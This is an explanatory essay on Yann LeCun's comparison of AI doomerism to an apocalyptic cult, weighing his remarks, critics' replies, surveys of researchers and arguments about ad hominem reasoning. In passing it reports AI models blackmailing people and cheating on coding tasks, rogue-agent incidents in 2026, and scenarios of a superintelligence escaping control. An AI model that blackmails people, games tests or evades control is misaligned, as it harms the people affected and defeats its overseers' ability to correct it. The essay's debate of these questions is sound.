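# Yann LeCun's description of AI doomerism as an apocalyptic cult, and the replies

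## What LeCun wrote, and about whom

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, and who thinks the fear that AI will wipe out humanity is nonsense. Since 2023 he has said in posts and interviews that the people who spread this fear resemble an apocalyptic religion or cult. His critics reply that he attacks the people without rebutting their arguments, and he has answered them. The view he objects to, AI doomerism, is that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The word "doomer" is used mostly by opponents of this view. The people he has in mind usually talk about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

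LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). The three also received the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering in 2025, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Hinton and Bengio have both come to think that AI could be catastrophic, so the dispute divides the small group of people with the best claim to have founded the field. LeCun was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook. He now has his own company in Paris, AMI Labs, which builds "world models", AI systems meant to learn how their surroundings behave.

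The people on the other side come largely from two overlapping groups, the rationalist community and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist community is a movement concerned with better reasoning and, from early on, with AI risk. It grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, argues that a machine much smarter than people would most likely kill everyone. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* introduces LessWrong as an "online community for discussion of rationality". EA is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. Part of it gives priority to AI risk, while other parts spend their money on malaria nets or farm animal welfare. Plenty of people who fear AI, including Hinton, belong to neither group.

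### "Cult" and "religion"

By April 2023, Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, had quoted LeCun in an essay as calling AI doom "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion" and a cause of "medieval obscurantism". The word "cult" appears later that year, in the introduction to TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*. TIME wrote that LeCun had dismissed existential fears as "preposterous" and akin to an "apocalyptic cult", but it did not date the second phrase or quote the sentence it came from. The interviewer asked him about "preposterous" but not about the cult comparison.

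The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* gives a fuller account. Somebody had shared screenshots from the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. In them, people described months of grief, panic about their families and trouble sleeping. LeCun responded by calling the doomsayers "apocalyptic cults". He added, "Pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate". The article is undated, but it credits a screenshot to X and describes the AI researcher François Chollet as still at Google. That places it between July 2023, when Twitter was renamed X, and November 2024, when Chollet left Google.

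The word "cult" comes from two short fragments, and "religion" from a third. Two outlets reported nearly the same phrase, which is decent evidence that LeCun used it, probably more than once. It is unclear from the fragments how literally he meant it. "Akin to" is TIME's wording and makes the remark only a comparison. "Indistinguishable from" is LeCun's own wording and is a stronger claim. The Decoder describes him as calling the doomsayers cults outright, but "calling" is the reporter's word.

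The same article also contains the phrase "eschatological cults" (eschatological means concerned with the end of the world or the final fate of humanity), which is Chollet's, though readers could easily attribute it to LeCun. As The Decoder paraphrases him, Chollet applied it more broadly than LeCun's charge, to both the doomers and the "singularitarians", people who expect AI to bring abundance and bliss within a couple of decades. He had heard from members of both camps who had stopped saving for retirement. No known post by LeCun uses the word "eschatological". Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse*, a February 2026 essay that places AI doomers in a long line of public predictions of the end, also uses the word, but in the essayist's own voice.

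LeCun has become associated with other people's religious language in much the same way. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a long essay against the doomers, and Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, summarised it alongside LeCun's views. That article's description of EA as a "cult-like" social movement comes from the summary of Andreessen's essay. Three years later, French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* said in its headline that LeCun had torched AI's "safety priesthood" on stage at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair. The phrase may well be the headline writer's. The article quotes LeCun saying "hypnotized" and "a bit of a delusion" about people who expect larger language models to lead to superintelligence, many of whom are not afraid of it at all.

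LeCun's phrase "medieval obscurantism" is a charge about policy, although "medieval" may bring the Church to mind. In late 2023 he posted that obscurantism is the idea that knowledge is too dangerous for people to have. In another post from the same weeks, his example was communist Romania, where owning a typewriter required a licence. Someone can be an obscurantist in this sense without belonging to a cult. LeCun used the phrase again in a 2026 keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, later than any of his dated uses of "cult". Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* and singled out the phrase with approval, along with LeCun's comparison of AI to the printing press.

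### Remarks that call the warnings wrong

Most of LeCun's criticism of AI doomerism uses no religious language. A May 2023 essay, *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be …*, complains that he kept calling people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers". Kahn reports that at a Meta event in Paris that June, LeCun said the scenario in which engineers accidentally build a superintelligence that escapes before anyone notices "is just preposterous". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes him calling an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". When The Wall Street Journal asked him in October 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he answered "complete B.S.", a reply repeated in TechSpot's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse*. In May 2026, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann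 LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", and expressed worry about depressed high-school students.

These remarks are rude, but "preposterous" and "complete B.S." describe a claim and don't imply that the people who believe it belong to a group. "Professional scaremongers" describes people and hints at their motives.

Journalists have sometimes reported LeCun's criticism of an idea as criticism of the people who hold it. In the sentence Kahn quotes, LeCun calls a scenario preposterous, but in the article's headline the word describes the doomers themselves. A few months later, TIME's interviewer told him, "You've called AI doomers 'preposterous.'" LeCun didn't object and went straight on to explain why he thought the scenario was wrong. Counting his insults from headlines gives too high a number, though the true number is not small.

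His posts from the following winter have the same mixture. *Yann LeCun Tweets*, a public collection of his posts from about late December 2023 to late January 2024, includes his proposal for a "DeTuring Award" for people who keep trying to deter society from using computers "by scaring everyone with imaginary risks". It also includes his wish to readers for a "Happy Doom-Free New Year". The words "cult" and "religion" don't appear in the collection, although it cuts many of the longer posts short. A month of posts proves little about a three-year period, but it suggests that LeCun mocked AI doomerism routinely and compared it to a cult only occasionally.

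### Who the doomers are

In 2023, LeCun usually had Eliezer Yudkowsky in mind when he wrote about doomers. The two argued directly on Twitter that April, and readers of *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* later examined the exchange in detail. When TIME asked LeCun why he was so sure that AI would not threaten the world, he began with what "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world are saying", using Yudkowsky's name for a type of person. In November 2023, he wrote that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had jump-started the "AI doomer movement" and was now trying to keep it from extremism.

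LeCun has generally put Hinton and Bengio in another category. Speaking to TIME, he attributed Hinton's change of mind to ordinary scientific error, saying that Hinton overrates language models, concludes that smarter machines may come soon, and wrongly assumes that an intelligent thing will want to take over. Kahn reports that LeCun suggested his two friends suffer from a failure of imagination. Neither explanation implies that they belong to a cult. He was less polite on social media, where in autumn 2023 he shared someone else's list of the "psychology" of AI alarmists, on which Hinton was an "ultra-leftist" and Bengio a "hopelessly naive idealist", and admitted that he had giggled. Still, his treatment of the two is hard to reconcile with a reading of "apocalyptic cult" that covers everyone who warns of extinction.

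At the Paris event in June 2023, LeCun was already saying that companies backed the licensing of AI models to quash open-source competitors, meaning developers who let anyone download and modify their models. Meta, his employer, was the largest company on the open-source side. He made the complaint most fully in an eleven-point post titled "The Doomer's Delusion", which Muffett copied out in full in *It's nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*. LeCun writes most of the post in the voice of the doomers. It starts with the belief that AI is likely to kill us all. The doomers conclude from this that there should be a monopoly for a few tightly regulated companies, a remote kill switch, permanent liability for whoever builds a model, and a ban on open-source AI. The remaining points are tactics: professing to like open source, frightening the public with "prophecies of doom",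 setting up a one-person safety institute to look respectable, taking money from "well-intentioned but clueless billionaires", and claiming that most prominent scientists agree.

Muffett's copy of the post has no date, but the post is very probably from 2023 or 2024, because the demands in it match the fights in those years over the European Union's AI Act and a California bill on AI safety. The word "cult" does not appear in it. LeCun wavers over whether the doomers are sincere, describing people who have fooled themselves in the title and first point, but people who are fooling others in much of the second half. The donors are the only people he clearly credits with good intentions.

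LeCun mentions the same donors in his "apocalyptic cults" remarks. The Decoder reports that he spoke of a "relatively small number of radicals" with "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" and major influence on lawmakers, and said this was why it had become necessary to oppose them. So when he does use the word "cult", he means this fairly small group of radicals. The frightened people on the PauseAI server look more like its victims. Around the turn of 2024, LeCun also wrote, in French, that a mysterious organisation had paid for a propaganda campaign before the AI Act negotiations to get open-source AI banned across Europe.

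In 2025 a user of the social network Threads asked LeCun whether Dario Amodei was a doomer, a hype man or both. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models and warns about their dangers. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun answered, "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human level). LeCun said Amodei either was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex" and thought that only he was enlightened enough to be trusted with the technology. LeCun also called him "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems".

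In his "apocalyptic cults" remarks, LeCun described pessimists who give up and await their fate. That description doesn't fit Amodei well, because he runs one of the leading companies building the technology he warns about. So LeCun accused him of dishonesty and conceit instead, without mentioning a cult.

LeCun's widest target so far is effective altruism (EA) as a whole. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview Fortune published on 1 October 2026 after a run of incidents with rogue AI agents, he said that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push, and made clear that he meant EA. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling EA "super toxic" and "a complete disaster", and saying that its followers inside the AI companies suffer from a "paranoia" that leads them to bad decisions. He now called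 Amodei "completely deluded" and, later in the conversation, "crazy". Amodei has denied being an effective altruist. LeCun replied that Amodei keeps his distance in public but is "totally into it", and pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the large EA-aligned funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

LeCun was already hostile to EA before 2026. In November 2023 he shared a lapsed member's complaint that "effective altruist" had come to mean "AI doomer", and commented that the movement had fallen down "a kind of purity spiral". That remark was about how the movement had changed and left room for the parts that hadn't, whereas "super toxic" covers all of EA. Constantin describes EA as the movement focused on the risks AI poses to humanity, which makes the insult seem more precise than it is. Taken at face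 value, it also applies to people in EA whose main interest is malaria.

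## The case that AI doomerism works like an apocalyptic cult

LeCun's reasons for his "apocalyptic cults" remark are the effect of prophecies of doom on the people who hear them, and the money and political influence behind those prophecies. These objections have little to do with religion. Other writers have developed the religious comparison in more detail, and some of them also apply it to AI's enthusiasts.

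### Despair

In his argument about despair, as The Decoder reports it, LeCun concedes that a risk may be real even if it scares people, and that fear can help when it makes them look for solutions. He says people who understand technology do look for solutions, or at least hope that enough investment will produce them, but most people just feel powerless, and some become angry or depressed. Others turn to political remedies that he thinks are sometimes radical and impractical, such as reducing growth or halting progress.

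The people who told François Chollet they had stopped saving for retirement fit this account. Some were sure that AI would kill them within ten or twenty years. If they are wrong, they will be poor in old age. But Chollet did not indicate how many such people there are, and anyone who expected to be dead by then would stop paying into a pension, whether they had heard it from a preacher or a doctor. Their behaviour shows that they believe the prediction, but it is weak evidence that a group has a strong influence over them.

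The evidence of wider distress is uneven. One X user picked out the PauseAI messages from a server that attracts worried people, and said that the warnings didn't affect everyone there the same way. The messages clearly show suffering, but not how common it is. They also fit LeCun's argument badly, because PauseAI is a campaign group, and people who join a campaign haven't given up.

His claim about high-school students is even weaker. He told Axios that "a small proportion" of them were "kind of depressed" because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. He offered no data and didn't separate the fear of extinction from the fear of unemployment.

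The best-sourced reports concern people who work on AI. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that some staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress, because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Forlini mentions the report alongside LeCun's comment that people in the labs "are having mental issues", which he connects with EA. Reports of distress at four organisations are hard to dismiss, but testing dangerous systems all day might distress people of any philosophy.

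LeCun's argument depends most on the claim that fear leads people to give up, but past fears of catastrophe have sometimes led people to act. Ben Landau-Taylor, a critic of the doomers, describes in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* a century of predictions that technology was about to destroy civilisation. Dread of another world war helped to create the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships. In the 1970s, amid predictions that pollution would make the planet uninhabitable, most rich countries made industry clean up its waste, and the problem mostly went away. The predictions were exaggerated, but the people who believed them responded by passing laws, which LeCun seems to worry about more than people giving up.

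### Money, and the threat to open models

EA has a great deal of money and political influence. The philosopher Alice Crary (2024) says that it directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year and shapes policy with little accountability. In *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), the anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman says that rationalists and effective altruists built a "vast, well-funded ecosystem" to spread their ideology. Board members with ties to the two movements briefly removed Sam Altman as head of OpenAI in late 2023, according to the same article. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes groups that recruit video creators, including some who cover romance novels or tech tips, to warn their audiences about rogue AI.

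"The Doomer's Delusion", the post that Muffett copied, gives LeCun's view of what the influence is meant to achieve. Its first five points lead from the belief that AI is likely to kill us all to a ban on open-source AI.

Most of the steps do make sense together. A remote kill switch can't shut down copies of a model on other people's machines, and few developers would give a model away if they were liable forever for what others did with it. A law with such requirements could therefore end open-source AI without banning it by name. LeCun accuses the doomers of planning roughly this when he describes them as claiming to like open source while calling for an agency to oversee it.

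The post attributes a single plan to two groups with different aims, and the monopoly for a few companies suits only one of them. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it, so he has no reason to want a few companies to build it, and he calls for the work to stop. A monopoly appeals to someone who thinks that AI is dangerous in other people's hands but safe enough in his own, which is close to how LeCun describes Amodei.

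LeCun was clearer in October 2023, when he accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying" that would leave a small number of companies in control of AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). This is an ordinary complaint about businesses that want rules to keep out competitors, and it doesn't depend on AI doomerism being a cult.

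This argument depends on executives gaining from frightening people, and LeCun has made conflicting statements about whether they do. In May 2026 he told Axios that AI chief executives have a "vested interest" in talking up the power of their products. In October he told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

Neither of the two measures the post seems to refer to led to a ban. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 with lighter duties for most open models, and California's governor vetoed the state's bill the same year. Either the radicals had less influence than LeCun thought, or people like him opposed them successfully.

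### The comparison with religion

Scholars compared AI with religion long before LeCun did. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI" that the robotics and AI writers Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil resembled ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. In his account, both groups felt alienated from a corrupt world and expected a perfect new one, where they would live in purified bodies. But Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists promising a paradise.

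In the Just Tech essay, Ruby Thelot extends the comparison to the doomers. Thelot finds six stages in most apocalyptic stories: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by some higher power, and a utopia. In the AI version, people are stuck in imperfect bodies, the prophecy is that AI will free them, mass unemployment follows, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals threatens everyone. Then a brilliant researcher works out how to give it the right goals, and abundance arrives.

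The doomers mainly contribute the threat to this story. Most of the promise comes from the optimists, as Thelot partly acknowledges. Landau-Taylor points out that such Christian movements expected Christ to transform society into a permanent utopia, whereas the modern predictions mostly end in destruction. Yudkowsky has held that a superintelligence with the right goals could create a heaven, but he forecasts that we won't get one, and he doesn't expect believers to survive when others die.

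The pattern is also very loose. Thelot's example of a rescue in a secular story is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and a correct warning about a real asteroid would match much of the list.

Stronger evidence is that some rationalists have deliberately created a ritual. In December 2025, nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley theatre for Secular Solstice, an annual ceremony with a choir, speeches, and lights that dim and come back. Its founder, Raymond Arnold, has described his role in the community as "village priest". According to Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*, he told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it", and thought this might be the last Solstice.

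The ceremony understandably reminds outsiders of a church. But a director of the choir said she was less "doomy" than Arnold, and a small minority of the audience felt alienated or annoyed. Arnold himself later wrote that AI pessimism shouldn't be the main theme of future ceremonies because that wouldn't be healthy.

The philosopher Émile Torres makes the broadest version of the charge. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs about the future, including rationalism, EA and transhumanism (the hope of overcoming the limits of the human body through technology). In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" and includes the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. In the same article, the philosopher Seth Lazar replies that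 the idea is polemical and ignores much of AI's history. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to being placed in the same movement as Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did.

Torres has also called EA "a dangerous cult". As evidence, *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) cites the crypto fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a founder of EA had encouraged to get rich for charity, and an $18.5 million manor near Oxford. These are good reasons to distrust some of EA's leaders, but greed and hypocrisy are common in organisations that nobody calls cults. Torres is also an awkward ally for LeCun, because Torres thinks the race to build human-level AI will end in human extinction.

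Johannes Jaeger, whose 2023 essay quoted LeCun's "apocalyptic religion" line, directed the charge at those who exaggerate AI's powers. That group includes many people who have no fear of AI. The charge mostly doesn't apply to LeCun, who told Axios that current AI is "still not very good at reasoning" and that the technology is "just another set of tools".

### Predictions that nothing could refute

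Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more careful version of the religious charge, one about method, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and write that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that training gives an AI preferences nobody intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream, and that a powerful enough AI with such preferences would kill everyone.

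Barnett and his co-authors object that this theory makes no testable predictions about today's weaker systems. If an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that its makers trained it to seem friendly. By the same reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office may be planning to poison everyone. The three say the method is closer to theology than to science because it relies on parables and long chains of abstract reasoning about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist.

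The objection works against anyone who counts both good and bad AI behaviour as confirmation. But the three also write that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely, if ever, catch them doing so. If the theory makes a prediction that turns out to be wrong, it is falsifiable. Their own alternative is at least as flexible. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI models blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks and produced antisemitic rants. The three reply that humans do such things too, so the cases point to human drives. They could say the same of almost any AI misdeed, because humans have done almost all of them.

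A commenter on the EA Forum replied that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, so their absence from weak ones proves little. The logic is sound, but the commenter concedes much of the complaint, because the decisive test would come too late to be useful. In the meantime, researchers can check whether milder forms of these dangers grow or shrink as AI improves. The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 are the right kind of evidence for this, whichever side they favour.

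### Whether the communities behave like cults

Many scholars of religion consider "cult" a term of abuse and speak instead of "new religious movements". People who study harmful groups tend to focus more on how a group treats its members than on what it believes. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's well-known 1981 test requires a charismatic leader whom members come to worship, coercive persuasion, and exploitation of members by those at the top. It doesn't include a prophecy of the end, which is essential to an apocalyptic movement.

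People use the word "cult" more loosely in ordinary speech. Spencer Greenberg guesses on his podcast, Clearer Thinking, that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start to call a group "cult-y" when it has three or four of them. The rationalists have at least an unusual set of strong beliefs and a founder whom many of them admire.

For the August 2025 essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups at the edge of the community. Several said that the early writings of Yudkowsky, the founder, provide the raw material for a cult, because they seem to promise an art of thinking that will solve readers' problems and let them shape humanity's future. But Brennan finds him uninterested in leading one. He stays out of the community's organisations, keeps company with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation.

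Most members don't live apart from critics either, whereas a cult would expel people who disagreed. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity to extinction.

Some of the small groups Brennan describes fit the label. The best known, the Zizians, are a loose band of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. Researchers at Leverage Research lived together and mostly dated and socialised within the group, and some came to believe in demons. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, answered objections by sending a follower who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

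Brennan's interviewees mostly blamed the groups' beliefs for the harm, but those beliefs were usually about something other than AI. The Zizians held that one should always escalate when threatened, and Leverage had a grand theory of psychology. Fear of AI caused harm less directly. People who expected extinction but lacked the skills to help prevent it attached themselves to any project that seemed important, and the enormous stakes made small quarrels feel huge. This is the best evidence for LeCun's view that doomerism harms the people who believe it.

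Brennan's evidence is limited because Brennan knows many of the interviewees personally and has no comparison group. One interviewee suspected rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people. The same belief also did some good. A depressed and unemployed young man at Benton House, an early rationalist group house, got out of bed to learn programming because he thought the future of the universe depended on it. He now works as a programmer.

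EA looks worst on exploitation. Alter (2023), in *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better*, reported that seven women said they had experienced harassment, coercion or sexual assault within the community. The accusations are serious, but they don't show that the movement as a whole controls its members, many of whom do little more than give to charity.

Andreessen made the harshest version of the cult charge in April 2026, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. He wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for violence by their followers. The 20-year-old suspect had spent time on an anti-AI chat server and had cited Yudkowsky's influence, though a writer's influence on a reader is much weaker than a cult's control of a member. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, and AI-safety advocates overwhelmingly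 condemned the attack.

Nobody can yet judge how the movement would respond to a failed prophecy. Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates, so he can't miss one. "AI 2027", an influential scenario published in 2025, later added a note explaining that 2027 had been its writers' single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor thinks the public gives an apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then quietly loses interest.

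### Who shares the worry

In the last point of "The Doomer's Delusion", LeCun calls the prominent scientists who agree with the doomers "an infinitesimal minority in the AI community". In the best-known survey on this, from late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a ten percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of the people invited didn't answer, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but such a bias could hardly make an infinitesimal minority look like 38 percent.

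LeCun's case is stronger if agreeing with the doomers means thinking that AI will probably kill us all, since the median answers were only five or ten percent. Landau-Taylor dismisses Grace's collections of forecasts because they can't be used to predict when superhuman AI will arrive. He may be right about that, but a survey is still a good way to find out how many researchers are worried.

The survey is three years old, and the newer evidence is less systematic. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown around the same time. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, adds that Coxon gave up company shares that would have vested two months later, and that Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him. In November, The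 New Voice of Ukraine relayed an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their newest internal models (*OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*).

Duncan argues that the loudest warnings about AI come from a single internet subculture whose former members work at the labs. A lab founded by people worried about AI will also tend to hire more of them, so the people giving these warnings are not a random sample.

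The cult explanation doesn't fit Hinton and Bengio. They were well known in academic machine learning long before LessWrong existed, and they became alarmed late in their careers. LeCun attributes Hinton's alarm to ordinary scientific error. If Hinton could come to fear extinction through such an error, so could many less famous researchers, and LeCun would not need a cult to explain their fear.

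## The reply that the label is ad hominem

LeCun's critics call the cult comparison ad hominem, meaning that he uses facts about the people who make a claim as an argument against the claim. Even if everyone who warns of extinction from AI belonged to an apocalyptic cult, AI might still kill us all. Whether it does will depend on how capable the machines become, how they behave and whether people can stop them, and nobody can learn any of that by studying the habits of rationalists.

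The wider mistake is the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by the fire and dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is a very poor reason to believe anything about benzene, but other chemists confirmed the ring by experiment.

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis named one version of the fallacy "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy called Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he says so only because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he will never need to refute anybody. Lewis argued that you have to show that someone is wrong before you explain why he believes it. If you suspect that a man's belief in his large bank balance is wishful thinking, Lewis said, you have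 to do the sums yourself first, and his psychology is relevant only if they come out wrong.

By this rule LeCun may talk about cults once he has shown that the warnings are mistaken. He thinks he has, and he usually gives reasons besides the label. In the TIME interview he spent most of his answer about doomers on jet engines and on why intelligence needn't bring a wish to dominate. Readers therefore have to judge his arguments about AI before they can tell whether the cult comparison is Bulverism. Some of his remarks are also plain insults, which are rude but aren't fallacies unless they are offered as reasons for something.

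He came closer to Bulverism in a post from autumn 2023, quoted in VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*. Just after praising Meta as the one big technology company "not lying about AI existential risk", he said that he hadn't accused anyone of lying and that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong. He blamed an "unwarranted superiority complex", which in his view made them believe that only they could be trusted with AI and that superhuman AI was "just around the corner". LeCun was using their psychology to explain their answer to a technical question, how soon superhuman AI will arrive.

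### When facts about the source count

Facts about a speaker do matter when you have to take his word for something. If a mechanic says your brakes are failing, it is sensible to ask whether he earns a commission on new ones. The commission no longer matters once he takes off the wheel and shows you that the pads have worn down to the metal.

The best-known warning about AI, from May 2023, was a single sentence followed by hundreds of signatures. It contained no argument, so its force came entirely from who had signed it, and asking about the signatories was fair. Yudkowsky and Soares's book does contain an argument, but most readers can't check every step. Some of the steps concern how training shapes an AI's behaviour, and for those readers have to trust somebody. The best defence of LeCun's interest in what the doomers are like is that most of the public will never examine the case for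 AI doomerism in detail and will believe it or not depending on whom they trust.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference the cult charge could make. A reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, then learns that a community of people who have studied AI risk endorses the claim. She thinks they would be three times as likely to endorse it if the danger were real, say 60 percent against 20 percent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, she should multiply her odds by three. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19, so her new odds are 3 to 19, or about 14 percent.

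Now LeCun persuades her that this community would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, because its members are committed to a prophecy. Their endorsement then gives her no information, so she returns to 5 percent. She doesn't go to zero, because her original 5 percent never depended on them. To go below 5 percent, she would have to think the community is more likely to endorse false dangers than real ones, which would be hard to believe even of a cult. If she is only partly persuaded, and thinks the community had a 40 percent chance of endorsing a false claim rather than 20, she ends up at about 7 percent.

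Other witnesses still count if she dismisses the community's warning. Suppose Geoffrey Hinton also warns her, and she gives his word the same weight as the community's. If she trusts both and treats them as independent, her odds are 9 to 19, or about 32 percent. Without the community's warning, her estimate is 14 percent, which is still almost three times where she began. Hinton has talked to some of the same people and knows their arguments, so he isn't completely independent, and she should multiply her odds by less than three for his warning. But unless he is merely repeating what they told him, she should multiply them by more than one.

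The calculation leaves out any argument she has checked herself. If she found the reasoning sound, learning that its inventors are odd gives her no reason to change her mind.

### April 2023: Yudkowsky

During an argument on Twitter in April 2023, LeCun told Yudkowsky that his scaremongering was hurting people. Yudkowsky had made himself easy to criticize when, asked on a podcast for advice to high-school students, he told them not to expect to live long.

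LeCun's complaint is an appeal to consequences rather than a strictly ad hominem argument. The harm a warning does is not evidence that the warning is false. A tsunami siren frightens people whether or not there is a wave. The complaint is a good reason to talk carefully to teenagers, but it is a reason to stop warning them only if the danger is imaginary or nobody can do anything about it.

Yudkowsky replied that LeCun, as a lead employee at Facebook, had contributed to many cases of teenage depression, "if that's considered an issue of knockdown importance". He said he wasn't claiming that LeCun's conduct could excuse his own, which would be the fallacy called *tu quoque* ("you too").

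The comparison with Facebook has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it is a fair test of LeCun's principle. If depressing some teenagers were enough reason to stop doing something, that would apply to Facebook too. The comparison is less fair as an accusation. LeCun ran research at Meta, and readers of the exchange disagreed about how responsible that made him for what Facebook does to its users.

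LeCun's answer depended on the comparison of AI risk to an asteroid. "Scaremongering about an asteroid" is pointless if there is no asteroid, and he thought there was none. This is consistent, but his complaint about harm then assumes that he is right about AI, so it can't be evidence that he is. He was still making the complaint in May 2026, when he said of the depressed high-school students that such warnings have "a profound effect on their psychology" (Fortune, 2026). He advised students to go to college anyway and, according to Axios, to "study things with a long shelf life", which is good advice if he is right about AI.

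LeCun also brought up credentials in the same period. He wrote that scientists learn how to avoid deluding themselves by doing a PhD, satisfying an advisor and getting their papers through peer review. Yudkowsky has no PhD. This is a reasonable point about how much to trust a stranger's judgement, but it carries less weight because Hinton and Bengio, who have been through as much peer review as almost anyone, have become alarmed too. PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us* recalls that when Elon Musk challenged LeCun's own credentials in 2024, LeCun pointed to 80 technical papers from the previous two years, and Musk told him he was "going soft".

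Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI and shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, published a transcript of the argument and wrote that readers must recognise that LeCun was "acting in bad faith and failing to make valid arguments". He supported the second charge, mainly by attacking LeCun's suggestion that corporate law shows how to control AI. He had much less evidence of bad faith. He mostly pointed to the poor quality of the arguments, but people often sincerely believe poor arguments. One reader found the accusation of bad faith baffling, since LeCun presumably wants to live too.

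Some readers on LessWrong, where Mowshowitz had posted the transcript, defended LeCun. One objected that Mowshowitz had accused LeCun of seeing no risk at all, when the post Mowshowitz linked to didn't say that. This reader took LeCun to mean that the danger is low today and looks manageable, and that people can think again if things get worse. Mowshowitz edited the line, but also quoted LeCun's remark that the worst that could happen was that nobody would work out how to make such systems safe and "we won't deploy them". The reader agreed that this was an unreasonably low estimate of the risk, but still thought it worth distinguishing "there is no threat" from "we will see the threat and stop".

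Another defender thought people were being uncharitable. He pointed out that LeCun had a rough plan for building safe AI and saw safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft safe. He added that LeCun is "a Turing Award winner, for God's sake". Readers can examine the plan for themselves. The award is a reason to take LeCun's word more seriously, but also that of Hinton and Bengio, who won it with him.

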